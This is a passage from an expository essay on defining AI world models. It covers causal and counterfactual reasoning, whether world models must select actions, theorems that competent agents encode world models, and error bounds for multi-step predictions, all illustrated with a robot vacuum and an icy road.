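Researchers could test this by training a series of networks on the same world with increasingly varied data, then plotting each network's compression and distinction scores against its next-step error. The test histories would have to include routes nobody would normally take and sequences much longer than those in training. If the compression score approached 100% as the next-step error fell, a high prediction score on such varied histories would be good evidence of state tracking. If it levelled off well below 100%, even a very high prediction score would not be enough on its own. The random-walk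 taxi network's compression score of 50% suggests that the score might level off, but this is evidence from only one network.

For a single system, the best evidence would be a test on pairs of histories that researchers chose after training. The robot would reach the living room many times by both routes, with different doors open and different amounts of charge left. Its model would have to predict the same futures whenever the state was the same, and different futures whenever a difference in the state would eventually affect what happened.

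## Is counterfactual reasoning a separate requirement?

A model that passed that test would correctly predict what can happen next from each state. Many authors also expect a world model to reason counterfactually, in the strict or the wider sense. Someone watching cars on a winter road can ask how likely a driver who brakes is to skid. She can also ask how likely a driver would be to skid if she made him brake. After one driver has braked and skidded, she can ask whether he would have skidded if he hadn't braked.

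The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranged these questions in a hierarchy, and *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) sets it out formally.

| Level | Notation | Question about the road |
|---|---|---|
| Association (seeing) | p(y \| x) | How often do drivers who brake skid? |
| Intervention (doing) | p(y \| do(x)) | How often would drivers skid if someone made them brake? |
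| Counterfactual (imagining) | p(yₓ \| x′, y′) | This driver braked and skidded. Would he have skidded without braking? |

The last formula gives the probability that action x would have led to outcome y, in a case where someone in fact did x′ and got y′.

The wider use of "counterfactual" merges the lower two rows of this table. *Valerant* (2026), which describes a system for exploring and mapping game environments, and *World Reasoning Arena* both use the word for comparing possible futures. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, applies it to a photograph of a diver in mid-air, where any viewer can tell that the dive would end badly if the pool were empty. These are all intervention questions, because their answers don't have to be consistent with an outcome that has already happened.

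### Braking and ice

Suppose the road is icy half the time. Drivers brake on 90% of icy occasions and 10% of dry ones. Cars skid on 40% of icy occasions whatever the driver does, and never on dry ones. A thousand trips then look like this:

| | Icy trips | Dry trips | Skids | Skid rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trips where the driver chose to brake | 450 | 50 | 180 | 36% |
| Trips where the driver chose not to | 50 | 450 | 20 | 4% |
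| All trips, if everyone had to brake | 500 | 500 | 200 | 20% |
| All trips, if nobody could brake | 500 | 500 | 200 | 20% |

Recordings that don't show the ice cause the same problem as the robot vacuum's doorway recordings. A model trained on them would learn the rates of 36% and 4%. Those are good forecasts for someone watching from the roadside, but they would lead a self-driving car to needlessly avoid braking.

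The observed difference can even have the wrong sign. In an invented medical example from Bareinboim and colleagues, 74% of patients who took a drug survived, compared with 32% of those who didn't. Yet only 25% would survive if everyone took the drug, and 40% would survive if nobody did. The drug helps patients with a natural resistance to the disease and harms the rest, and doctors mostly gave it to the resistant patients, who could be identified by a symptom.

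Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, explain when a model's prediction for an action also gives the effect of imposing that action. Either the recorded actions must have been chosen at random, or the model's state must include everything that influenced both the action and the outcome. The recordings must also contain each action in each kind of state. If the camera on the road showed the ice, a model could learn that 40% of cars skid on ice with or without braking, and averaging over icy and dry roads would give the correct 20%. But if drivers always braked on ice, no number of recordings would show what happens when they don't. Good state tracking therefore helps a model get from association to intervention, but the training data must also include enough variety in actions.

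### A coin that nobody sees

Knowing the effect of every action doesn't determine what would have happened in a particular case. Suppose the robot vacuum can drive through a doorway slowly or fast, and its camera is mounted too high to see the floor. Here are two possible explanations of what happens. In both, the residents toss a fair coin before every attempt, and the result, which nobody sees, determines what is on the floor.

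In the toy world, the coin decides whether a toy lies in the doorway. If a toy is there, the robot gets stuck at any speed. In the rug world, the coin decides whether a rug lies flat or rumpled. The robot slips on a flat rug if it drives fast and catches on a rumpled one if it drives slowly.

| Hidden coin | Toy world, slow | Toy world, fast | Rug world, slow | Rug world, fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
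| Heads | Through | Through | Through | Stuck |
| Tails | Stuck | Stuck | Stuck | Through |

The robot gets through half the time in every column, so no experiment on its speed can distinguish the two worlds. Now suppose it drove fast and got stuck. In the toy world, the coin must have landed tails, and the robot would have got stuck at low speed too. In the rug world, the coin must have landed heads, and the robot would have got through at low speed.

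*WhatIf* (2026), a paper on robot arms, distinguishes a conventional world model, which gives a separate distribution of outcomes for each action, from a counterfactual one, which also specifies which outcomes go together by giving the joint distribution. In the table, a conventional model contains the column totals, and a counterfactual model also needs the rows.

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that, for almost every system, complete knowledge at one level leaves some questions at the next level open. "Almost every" means that a system drawn at random from any smooth distribution over systems has zero probability of being an exception. They note that exceptions can occur when the relationships are deterministic, and many popular example domains are exceptions of this kind. In chess, anyone who has the rules and the position before a blunder can work out the position after a different move,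 because chance and hidden facts don't affect it. Newton's laws allow the same kind of calculation for the planets. Counterfactual reasoning becomes a separate requirement only when chance or unobserved facts affect the outcome.

### Replaying the same case

Pearl's method for answering a counterfactual question has three steps. *Abduction* means inferring the hidden circumstances from what actually happened. *Action* means replacing the action taken with the alternative. *Prediction* means working out the result under the same circumstances. In the rug world, this means inferring heads from the failed fast attempt, changing "fast" to "slow", and predicting "through".

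Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, show that driving models usually skip abduction. One of their examples is a recording in which a car approaches a junction and another car, a red one, then emerges from a side street. The question is what the camera would have recorded if the first car had accelerated. The standard procedure gives the model the video up to the junction and the new trajectory:

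direct prediction = p(video | history, new action)

counterfactual = p(video under the new action | history, what actually happened)

The direct prediction never uses the frames that show the red car, so the model may generate a realistic video of an empty junction. That is a reasonable forecast but a wrong answer about that day. Two plausible videos of two actions answer the question only if they share the same hidden background facts, a condition that *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* calls the same-world constraint.

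To measure the error, Zhang and colleagues used CARLA, a driving simulator that can replay an episode with a different action. They tested two driving models, one that generates video by gradually removing noise and one that generates it piece by piece in order. Neither model's direct predictions matched the replays. The researchers then estimated the distance of everything visible in the original recording, redrew it from the new camera position, and had the same models fill in only what remained unseen. This recovered much more of what had happened, without retraining. The tests are short and the other road users follow a script, so the new action mainly changes the camera's viewpoint. The result shows that the models were missing evidence, but not how well they would predict other drivers' reactions.

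*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves a more general limit. World models trained only on what actually happened cannot answer strict counterfactual questions on their own, however much data they have and however large they are. They need an extra assumption, and the paper supplies one: the action and the hidden disturbance act as separate forces. Over a short time, this gives a simple correction:

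counterfactual outcome ≈ observed outcome + (prediction for the other action − prediction for the actual action)

For example, a model might predict that a boat travels 10 metres at full throttle and 5 metres at half throttle. If the boat ran at full throttle but travelled only 7 metres because of an undetected current, it would have travelled about 7 + (5 − 10) = 2 metres at half throttle.

On four simulators, the models explained 38–46% of the variation in the true counterfactual outcomes without the correction and 86–96% with it. The paper also tested planning in hindsight, or finding the action that would have reached the goal in a past event. The corrected models, which were imperfect but used evidence of how the event had turned out, succeeded in 35–69% of events. A planner that knew the simulator perfectly but lacked that evidence succeeded in only 14–23%.

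The correction is reliable only if its assumption holds. In the doorway, both speeds have the same predicted success rate, so the difference in brackets is zero and the formula implies that a robot that got stuck at high speed would also have got stuck at low speed. That is right in the toy world but wrong in the rug world, where the effect of speed depends on the hidden rug.

### Who needs the answer

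Assigning blame is the clearest case that needs counterfactual reasoning. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a patient who took a treatment and died, where a trial has shown that the treatment makes no difference to survival on average. As with the doorway, the patient might have died anyway or might have lived without the treatment, and the trial cannot show which. Explaining a single event raises the same problem, as do accident investigations and liability claims, which Zhang and colleagues give as uses for their method. Learning from one episode can also need counterfactual reasoning, because the learner has to separate a bad decision from bad luck.

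Ordinary planning doesn't seem to need counterfactual reasoning. A planner compares averages that depend only on the column totals, which are the same in the toy world and the rug world.

The strict counterfactual level adds information only about hidden circumstances that no longer affect the future. Suppose the robot gets stuck at high speed in the rug world and must decide whether to slow down on its next attempt. If the residents toss the coin before every attempt, the old rug position is irrelevant to that decision. If they leave the rug alone, the robot should slow down, but the rug's position is then part of the state because it still affects what happens next. In that case the robot can infer the position from the failed attempt by ordinary state tracking, and an experiment with two attempts in a row would distinguish the two worlds.

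Planning under changed conditions can work similarly. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) treats a change in the environment as an intervention. The planner keeps probabilities for what the current state is and which change has occurred, but it doesn't have to work out what would have happened in the past. The paper proves that the resulting planning problem keeps the mathematical structure that standard solution methods rely on.

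There is an exception when the goal refers to a counterfactual. Suppose a hospital wants never to give a treatment that kills a patient who would otherwise have lived. If the treatment works like the toy world, it changes no patient's outcome. If it works like the rug world, it saves every patient who would have died and kills every patient who would have lived. The survival rate is 50% either way, but the hospital would accept the first treatment and refuse the second.

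### What robust decisions reveal

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) provides a formal reason to require the intervention level. In its setup, an agent observes some facts about its environment, makes one decision and receives a payoff. Someone then changes the environment and tells the agent what the change was. The change could be fixing a variable at one value, shifting it, or choosing among such changes at random. If the agent makes the best decision after every such change, its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct the causes and probabilities behind everything that affects the payoff.

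The winter road illustrates how the reconstruction works. Suppose an agent bets on whether the next car will skid. A correct bet on "skid" pays 3 and a correct bet on "no skid" pays 1, so "skid" is the better bet when its probability is above 25%. We gradually increase the share of icy roads, and a perfect agent switches to "skid" when 62.5% of the roads are icy. At that point, the overall probability of a skid is 25%. Since cars never skid on dry roads, we can work out from the agent's bets alone that 25 / 62.5 = 40% of cars skid on ice.

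Next, we make the road icy half the time again and force everyone to brake. The perfect agent keeps betting on "no skid", because the probability of a skid is 20%. An agent that had learned only the observed rates would expect a 36% chance of a skid and switch to "skid", which lowers its average payoff from 0.8 to 0.6. The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* extends this intuition to earlier causes. To control its payoff under every disturbance, an agent must have learned what affects the payoff directly, then what affects those things, and so on.

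The theorem relies on several assumptions:

- The agent must cope with a very large set of changes, covering every variable in the environment and random mixtures of changes.
- The best decision must depend on the environment. Otherwise an agent could succeed by always doing the same thing.
- The decision must not affect the environment on which the payoff depends. A bet on a skid satisfies this, but most robot actions don't.
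- The result holds for "almost all" tasks. The exceptions are finely tuned, such as an environment in which some variable changes the spread of an outcome but never its average.

The result still holds if the agent is told what has changed, because an agent that can cope without this information can also cope with it. If the agent falls slightly short of the best payoff, the reconstruction is still possible but approximate, and its error grows in proportion to the shortfall. The third assumption, that the agent's actions do not change its environment, was the most serious restriction for world models. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) have since proved a version of the result without it in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*.

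The first assumption is the weak point, because no real agent copes with every possible change. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to reveal only part of the causal model. The theorem also concerns information that someone could extract from the agent's decisions, and does not prove that the agent contains a separate model.

The theorem also does not cover strict counterfactuals. The reconstructed model is enough to answer every intervention question about the relevant variables, but all such questions about speed have the same answers in the toy world and the rug world. If the hidden coin is not one of the variables, the reconstruction is the same for both. An agent could therefore be as robust as the theorem requires and have no basis for judging whether a slower attempt would have worked.

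### Tests with altered actions and premises

Most recent tests examine the intervention level, whatever their authors call it. In *World Reasoning Arena*, which scores models out of 100, eight video and world models averaged 57 when the instructions changed what the agent did, but only 43 when they changed the environment, for example by making it start to rain. The video generator MiniMax scored highest on environmental changes, at 51.7.

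In the planning tests, simulations from PAN, the team's own model, helped the planner complete about four more of the 15 household tasks (a gain of 26.7 percentage points) and about eleven more of the 47 tabletop tasks (23.4 points). With the other three models, the change ranged from one task fewer to one more in the household setting, and from one fewer to five more on the tabletop. The tests were small, and people judged the outcomes. Still, PAN's gains came from comparing possible futures, and no model had to revisit a past event. This fits the argument that planning needs only the intervention level.

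*A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future* (2026) has a stricter design for altered premises. Its benchmark contains 2,832 simulated scenes in which one object has been deleted, moved, resized or given a different mass, and the physics is rerun to find the correct result. The changes of mass are especially useful because they leave the first image exactly the same, so a model cannot get the right answer from a visible difference. Shen, Maksutova and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual World Models via Digital Twin-conditioned Video Diffusion*, build a model for this kind of question. It edits a written description of the scene, for example by removing an object, and generates a video from the edited description. They report the best results so far on two benchmarks, but what would happen if an object were removed is still a question about an altered premise.

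Evidence about language models is harder to interpret. Richens and Everitt noted in 2024 that these models had the best accuracy on causal reasoning benchmarks, but that researchers disagreed about how they did it and whether they were really reasoning causally. A model could have read the answer to a familiar question about aspirin and headaches in its training data, so a high score does not show which level of causal reasoning the model can do.

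A video model can answer strict counterfactual questions about its own simulations. *Twin Rollouts* (2026) has a model generate one sequence, change an action partway through, and generate the rest again with the same random noise. The noise corresponds to the hidden coin, and abduction is exact because the program recorded the noise. However, this doesn't guarantee that the model's counterfactual answers are correct for the real world. Two models could match every recording of real doorways even if one used its noise like the toy and the other like the rug.

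### What would settle it

The case against including strict counterfactual reasoning in a general minimum is strong. No model trained only on recorded events could meet the requirement without an added assumption, and nobody could check its answers outside a simulator, because nobody can replay the event. The requirement would also exclude a robot that tracked every door and predicted every drive correctly but could not determine whether a different speed would have helped on a past drive.

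The best remaining argument for making counterfactual reasoning a separate requirement is that it might help a system learn faster. The hindsight results don't test this, since they measure answers about past events and not later performance. A direct test would give two agents the same transition model and the same few episodes. Both would update their beliefs about the state and the environment in the ordinary way, but the second would also work out what its rejected actions would have led to. Both would then face new situations. If the second agent consistently did better, even when the first had equal computing time, that would be a reason to require counterfactual reasoning in models that must learn from little experience. If they did equally well, the requirement would apply only in domains that include questions about past cases, such as accident investigation.

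## Must a world model select actions?

An agent can use a world model to decide what to do, but the model need not select the action itself. When a robot vacuum leaves the kitchen, one part of its software may predict that driving to the hall will succeed nine times in ten, while another part chooses to drive there. People who argue about this often confuse the claim that a system must be able to choose actions to be a world model with the claim that a system that chooses well enough must contain one.

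### One forecast, many decisions

Chu and colleagues call the world model descriptive, because it estimates how the world changes, and the planner normative, because it serves a goal. This division keeps the model useful when the goal changes.

Separating the world model from action selection also helps engineers find faults. If the robot ends up in the kitchen with an empty battery, the model may have predicted that a shut door would be open. The owners may have moved the dock and forgotten to change the goal. Or the planner may have simulated only the kitchen route, although the model would have predicted a better result from the bedroom route. Engineers can swap in another planner or another model to see which part to repair. If "world model" meant the whole system, all three faults would count as errors in the world model.

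The weather emulator discussed earlier has no planner, and a farmer and an airline can act on the same forecast in opposite ways. If a world model had to select actions, we could turn the emulator into one by adding a few lines of code that close a greenhouse roof whenever it forecasts rain. That would be odd, because the added code wouldn't change any of the forecasts.

Chu and colleagues judge a world model by the decisions it makes possible. But they note that acting well also takes exploration, a well-specified reward and a good search. The result of such a test therefore depends on more than the model, as it does for Wang and colleagues' "actionable" rung.

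### What a map does for its user

Some philosophers of cognitive science would object that an internal structure represents nothing unless it serves some function for the system that contains it. William Ramsey called this demand the job description challenge in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007). Gładziejewski (2015) recounts in *Predictive coding and representationalism* that one of Ramsey's targets was the "bug detector" in a frog's visual system, a set of cells that respond to a bug and trigger a snap of the tongue. Ramsey argued that these cells are only a link in a causal chain, and that calling them a representation of the bug explains nothing further.

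Gładziejewski (2015), in *Explaining Cognitive Phenomena with Internal Representations*, proposes four conditions under which a structure does earn the name. A floor plan inside the robot would meet all of them:

- *Structural resemblance:* the relations among the structure's parts mirror those among the parts of the thing. The robot's records of the four rooms link up in a ring, as the rooms do, though they look nothing like rooms.
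- *Action guidance:* the robot's choice of route depends on the plan.
- *Detachability:* the robot can use the plan for rooms that it can't currently see.
- *Error detection:* the robot can discover that the plan is wrong, for example by bumping into a door recorded as open.

Gładziejewski offers the four conditions as jointly sufficient and explicitly denies that each is necessary, so a structure that lacks one of them may still be a representation. The weather emulator seems to fail the second condition, because it guides nothing unless somebody reads its forecasts, but that alone does not rule it out as a representation.

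Requiring a world model to guide action would not require it to select actions. Gładziejewski's standard example of a representation is an ordinary map, which guides people without choosing where they go. A representation of this kind needs a user, such as the planner in a robot or, for a forecast, a ship's captain. Gładziejewski also rejects the idea that a role in action is all there is to representation. *Action guidance is not enough, representations need correspondence too* (Gładziejewski, 2016) criticises theories that leave out the relation between a representation and its object.

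The objection is partly right. The cracks in a ceiling might match the layout of the flat by chance, but we can't sensibly say that they misrepresent the kitchen until somebody navigates by them. This is a good reason to require that some process use a model's contents, as the causal condition for state representations already does. The emulator meets that requirement as soon as it computes a forecast from its simulated atmosphere.

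Predictive coding makes it harder to separate the model from the planner. According to this theory, the brain constantly predicts its own sensory input and tries to reduce the error, either by revising the prediction or by acting to make it come true. For example, an animal expects not to be near a tiger, and running away makes that expectation correct. The animal's preference is therefore a prediction built into its model, rather than a goal held in a separate planner. But we can still ask whether the animal is right that running will increase its distance from the tiger, which depends on how the world works and not on the animal's desire to be safe.

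### Brooks and the good regulator

In "Intelligence without representation" (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can come from loops of perception and action alone, with no internal model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) describes his position this way before arguing against it.

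A Brooks-style vacuum cleaner would keep no record of the doors. It would drive at a doorway and turn round if it hit something. With a large battery, it would eventually clean every room it could reach. In the flat, where each bump uses a quarter of a charge, it would often run out of power before it found the dock. So whether an agent can do without a model depends partly on how serious its mistakes are.

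Conant and Ashby reached the opposite conclusion in their 1970 paper, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system." A regulator, such as a thermostat, keeps a system in a desired condition. Richens and colleagues argue that the theorem shows much less than its title claims. Under several strong assumptions, an agent that makes its environment as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same state. Conant and Ashby interpret this policy as a model because it assigns an action to each state.

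But the action may be the same every time. Suppose the robot's only task is to keep its own position predictable. It can do this by sitting in the dock whatever happens to the doors, so its policy assigns "stay" to all 16 door arrangements and contains no information about the doors.

### Asking the robot to bet

Richens and colleagues show that if an agent is good at achieving enough goals, someone who only watches its choices can estimate the transition probabilities of its environment with limited error. By "world model" they mean this estimate, as in the action-based view, and not a representation of the present state.

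The environment in the theorem has finitely many states and at least two actions. Its transition probabilities never change, and the agent always sees the full state. The agent must also be able to get from any state to any other. The flat doesn't meet this last condition, because a robot with an empty battery can never leave the kitchen. So suppose the robot has unlimited power and the doors stay open. The state is now the room the robot is in, and its two actions are to drive clockwise or anticlockwise round the ring.

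The simplest goals require something to be true now, at the next step or eventually, such as "eventually be in the living room". These can be chained into a longer goal, whose *depth* n is the number of sub-goals in the chain. A goal can also offer alternative chains, such as cleaning the kitchen and then the living room, or the living room and then the kitchen. Its depth is then the length of the longest chain.

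The agent is a deterministic policy that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. Its *failure rate* δ limits how far it may fall short of the best possible agent on any goal up to depth n:

agent's chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible chance of success

If the best possible chance of success is 81% and δ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 73% of the time. The theorem applies regardless of how the agent was built or trained, or whether its preferences are rational.

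Now suppose we want to know how often a drive from the kitchen to the hall succeeds. The true figure is 0.9, but we can only question the robot. We give it a goal with two alternatives:

- drive clockwise first, then succeed *at most* k times in 25 attempts at the kitchen-to-hall drive; or
- drive anticlockwise first, then succeed *more than* k times in 25 attempts.

We ask the question for every k from 0 to 25 and look only at the first move the robot would make. This move serves only to show which alternative the robot is going for. The robot may take as long as it likes to return to the kitchen between attempts.

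When k is 22, the chance of at most 22 successes is 46% and the chance of more is 54%, so a perfect agent drives anticlockwise. When k is 23, the chances are 73% and 27%, so it drives clockwise. The agent switches at 23, which is the median number of successes. The algorithm subtracts a half from 23 and divides by the number of attempts, which gives 22.5 / 25 = 0.90 without the robot having to make the 25 drives.

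An imperfect agent may switch at a different point. With a failure rate of 0.5, it may pick an alternative that is half as likely as the other, so it could switch as early as 22, which would make the estimate 0.86. Repeating the procedure for every room, action and outcome gives the whole transition model. The proof only requires the agent to be good at a small set of either-or goals like these, not at every goal of depth n.

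### How much the choices reveal

If P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ is the estimate, the theorem guarantees that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Twenty-five attempts correspond to a depth of 51, with one sub-goal for the opening move and two for each attempt.

| True probability P | Depth n | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51 | 0 | 0.10 |
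| 0.5 | 51 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 5,001 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 51 | 0 | 0.02 |

In the first row, the fraction is 0.5 / 50 = 0.01, and its square root is 0.10. The third row is more surprising because it shows that longer chains can make up for a much lower success rate. An agent with only 1% of the best possible success rate on chains of 5,001 sub-goals reveals as much as a perfect agent on chains of 51.

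The last row has the smallest error, but that error is twice the probability itself. Suppose the robot ends one drive in a hundred tangled in a cable. The chance of no tangle in 25 drives is 78%, so a perfect agent bets on "none", just as it would if tangles never happened. It makes the same bets for any probability below about 2.7%. An agent can therefore be perfect at this depth and know nothing about a rare event that ruins the robot. This matters to anyone who wants to set a threshold by limiting the error.

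The extracted model may also leave out some causes. Suppose the bedroom door and window often bang shut at the same moment. A robot that knows how often each combination occurs can plan for every goal in the flat without knowing which one moves the other. It would need to know that only if somebody changed the flat, for example by wedging the door open. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments, the subject of Richens and Everitt's earlier theorem, takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

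### When only the next step counts

At depth 1 the bound's denominator is zero, so it guarantees nothing. Richens and colleagues proved separately that no other method could provide a guarantee for agents whose goals all concern the next state.

Such an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to reach the target. From the kitchen, it would drive towards the hall whether that worked 90% of the time or 60%, as long as the other action was less likely to work. The proof uses an extreme case in which every action has the same effects. Every choice is then optimal whatever the probabilities are, so they can't be inferred from the agent's choices. This result is compatible with Brooks's position, because a machine that reacts perfectly to each situation as it arises may need no transition model if it doesn't have to do things in sequence.

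### A test on agents that had a model

Richens and colleagues also tried a simpler version of the algorithm on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount, and averaged the error over all transitions.

For agents trained for 10,000 steps, the average error was 0.066 when the algorithm used goals up to a depth setting of 10, and 0.032 at a setting of 100. For agents trained for 500 steps, it was 0.171 and 0.156. Raising the setting from 100 to 600 barely reduced the error in either case, probably because the remaining error came mostly from what the agents hadn't learned about the environment. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to any of them. The algorithm still recovered good models from agents that did well on average.

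That is encouraging for using the method on real agents, which will also fail at some things. But each of these agents learned an explicit transition model and planned with it. The experiment therefore shows that the algorithm can recover an existing model from an agent's choices alone, but it can't show that an agent built without a model would acquire one.

### Coin tosses and blindfolds

The theorem did not cover agents that act partly at random or agents that can't see the full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to both.

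For agents that act at random, the failure rate must be below 0.5. An agent that chose between the two alternatives by tossing a coin would succeed half the time for any k. That is always at least half the best possible rate, so the agent would have a failure rate of no more than 0.5 even though its choices give no information. If the failure rate is below 0.5, the agent has to favour the more likely alternative whenever the gap between the two probabilities is large enough. The estimate is worse than for a deterministic agent, but its error still shrinks to zero as the depth grows.

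Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. In the example with 25 attempts, the two alternatives together cover more than 33 million sequences of successes and failures. A choice between two simpler goals is enough, such as succeeding 21 times in a row or failing once. A perfect agent would choose 21 successes in a row (a 10.9% chance) over one failure (10%), but would choose one failure over 22 successes in a row (9.8%). Those two choices narrow the success rate to between 0.897 and 0.901.

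The extension to partial observation is stranger, because it holds even if every room looks the same to the robot. The goals set no time limit, so the robot can wander at random and will eventually make its 25 attempts, even if it never knows when it has made one or whether it succeeded. Only the first move takes skill, and the robot needs the right odds to choose it well. Cifuentes points out that the result depends on stating goals in terms of the true state. If the goals mentioned only what the robot observes, and everything looked the same, an agent could perform perfectly while knowing nothing about the flat. The result might also be false if there were a time penalty.

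The extension shows that the odds can be recovered from the policy, but it gives no evidence that the robot tracks its position. By the standards of the earlier sections, a system that can't estimate its present state lacks half of what a useful world model needs.

### A table that passes

Richens and colleagues describe the model as "encoded" in the agent's policy, and they add that their theorem doesn't show that the agent uses it, for planning or anything else. Their title says that agents "contain" world models, which most readers will take as a stronger claim.

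Two robots can follow the same policy, which determines the same model in both, even though only one of them uses a model. The first robot looks up its first moves in a table. For the kitchen-to-hall question, the table lists "anticlockwise" for every k up to 22 and "clockwise" from 23 on. Anyone can work out 0.90 from these entries, but no part of the table represents the doorway, and changing one entry leaves the others as they are. The second robot, which does use a model, stores the number 0.9 and calculates its answers from it. If we change that number to 0.5, its answers change together.

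Richens and colleagues have a good reply to part of this objection. Their algorithm receives no data about the environment, so the probabilities it recovers must come from the agent, whereas a trained probe may supply some of the information itself. They also distinguish their result from older theorems that fit beliefs and preferences to an agent's behaviour. Those theorems can assign a world model even to an agent that acts at random, but the probabilities their algorithm recovers have to match the real doorway.

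This establishes that the policy contains the information, and the table contains it too. However, the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, as Cifuentes notes, so nobody could write out a table for all goals of even modest depth. An agent that handles them all has to calculate its answers from something much smaller, and a set of transition probabilities is an obvious candidate. But this argument depends on the agent being competent at a wide range of goals, and the theorem needs only a few, which would fit in a table.

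Good choices are therefore evidence of a world model, and the evidence gets stronger as the goals become longer, more varied and less like those used in training. Finding the dock every night is weak evidence, because a fixed route or a homing beacon would be enough. Bad choices are even weaker evidence that an agent lacks a world model, because it may predict well but plan badly. Richens and colleagues accept that probes might find a model in such an agent when their own method doesn't. Choosing well can be evidence of a world model without being a requirement for one, just as a cough can be evidence of an infection even though some infections don't cause one.

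### Editing the doorway

It would be more reasonable to count action selection as part of a world model if researchers repeatedly found that a model's predictions for the same states and actions became worse whenever they connected it to a different planner. No experiment can decide how people should use a word, but this result would mean that the model and the planner are not separable in practice.

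The dispute about what competent agents contain is easier to test. Researchers could train agents that have no built-in transition model on a wide range of goals, extract the probabilities from their choices, and look for the part of each network that encodes the probability for a particular doorway. They could then edit that part to lower the kitchen-to-hall drive's success rate from 90% to 50%. A good agent's switch point should move from 23 to 12 or 13. The agent should also start to prefer the bedroom route from the living room to the hall when a goal allows no failed drives, even if it never trained on that goal.

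Richens and colleagues worry that editing tests of this kind are circular, because expecting an agent to respond sensibly to such changes assumes that it has a causal model. That seems too pessimistic, since the test can fail. If one edit changed all these choices in the predicted way, the agent would be using a world model. If researchers had to edit each choice separately, the theorem would still apply, but the agent would be more like the printed table.

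## How to set a threshold without requiring completeness

Every finite model leaves things out and gets some predictions wrong, so a usable threshold has to specify which omissions and errors disqualify a model. Anyone who claims a system has a world model can set such a threshold by naming five things, which the table applies to the robot vacuum. The example assumes that the owners have replaced its old battery, which lasted only four drives, with one that lasts 20.

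| What to name | What it settles | Robot vacuum |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | The situations in which the model must work | This flat while the residents are out, with any arrangement of the doors, starting room and charge |
| Variables | What the model must track | The robot's room, the four doors and the charge |
| Questions | What the model must answer | Where will the robot be, and with how much charge, after a given sequence of drives? |
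| Tolerance | How wrong an answer may be | 0.2 in total variation, a measure explained below |
| Horizon | How many steps ahead the answers must hold | Every step up to 20 drives |

The robot tours the flat before each test, so it has seen all the doors, and nobody moves them afterwards.

This claim is modest, but it can be false. It fails if the robot saw that the door between the kitchen and the hall was shut and its model still gives it a 90% chance of driving through. Bad predictions about other flats don't count against the model, and neither does ignorance of the chairs unless they affect where the robot ends up. The "local" world models described earlier limit the domain in the same way. A developer who announced only that a model "predicts the flat with 95% accuracy" would leave unclear whether the figure covered one drive or 20, and whether the model predicted the robot's room or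 its battery charge.

### Twenty drives on one charge

*Total variation* measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are by taking the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. If the robot gets through an open doorway 90% of the time and the model predicts 89%, the total variation is 0.01. It ranges from 0 for a perfect prediction to 1 for a completely wrong one.

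Errors build up when a model chains its predictions into a rollout. Suppose every one-step prediction in the domain is off by at most ε. After one drive, the predicted probabilities are off by at most ε, and the model starts its second prediction from there. If we applied the true transition rule to both the right and the wrong starting probabilities, the gap between them could not grow. The second prediction therefore adds only its own error, which is at most another ε. After H drives,

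error ≤ H × ε

A tolerance of 0.2 over 20 drives requires 20ε to be at most 0.2, so ε must be 0.01 or less.

Over long horizons this bound becomes useless, because it passes 1, the largest error possible. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, obtain a better one by following the overlap between the true and predicted probabilities. Each step preserves at least a share 1 − ε of that overlap, so

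error ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^H

| Largest one-step error ε | 20 drives, simple bound | 20 drives, better bound | 100 drives, simple bound | 100 drives, better bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.095 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.64 | Above 1 | 0.99 |

Some errors do grow this fast. Suppose one drive in a hundred leaves the robot permanently stuck in a tangled cable, and the model is perfect except that it leaves out tangles. After 20 drives, the true chance of being stuck is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%, but the model predicts zero. Lobel and Parr use the same kind of trap to prove that their bound can't be improved. Other errors of the same size grow much less. If a model predicts an 89% chance of success at each open doorway instead of the true 90%, it predicts a 9.7% chance of 20 successes in a row, when the true chance is 12.2%.

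The limit on ε has to hold in every situation in the domain, because an average would hide failures. A model could be perfect for 15 of the 16 door arrangements and off by 0.16 for the last, giving an average error of 0.01. Its 20-drive predictions for that last arrangement could be almost completely wrong.

If the owners care about every step of a run, not only the end, the errors also add up across steps. Suppose the robot can earn up to one point per drive. The model's expected score could then be off by 0.01 for the first drive, 0.02 for the second and so on, for a total of 2.1 points out of 20 over 20 drives, or 8.2 out of 40 over 40 drives. Doubling the number of drives roughly quadruples the error in points and doubles it as a share of the maximum. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes this growth as quadratic and says it is why some researchers keep rollouts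 to fewer than about ten steps. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls linear growth the best one can hope for in general. Both descriptions can be right for the flat, where the error grows quadratically in points and linearly as a share of the maximum.

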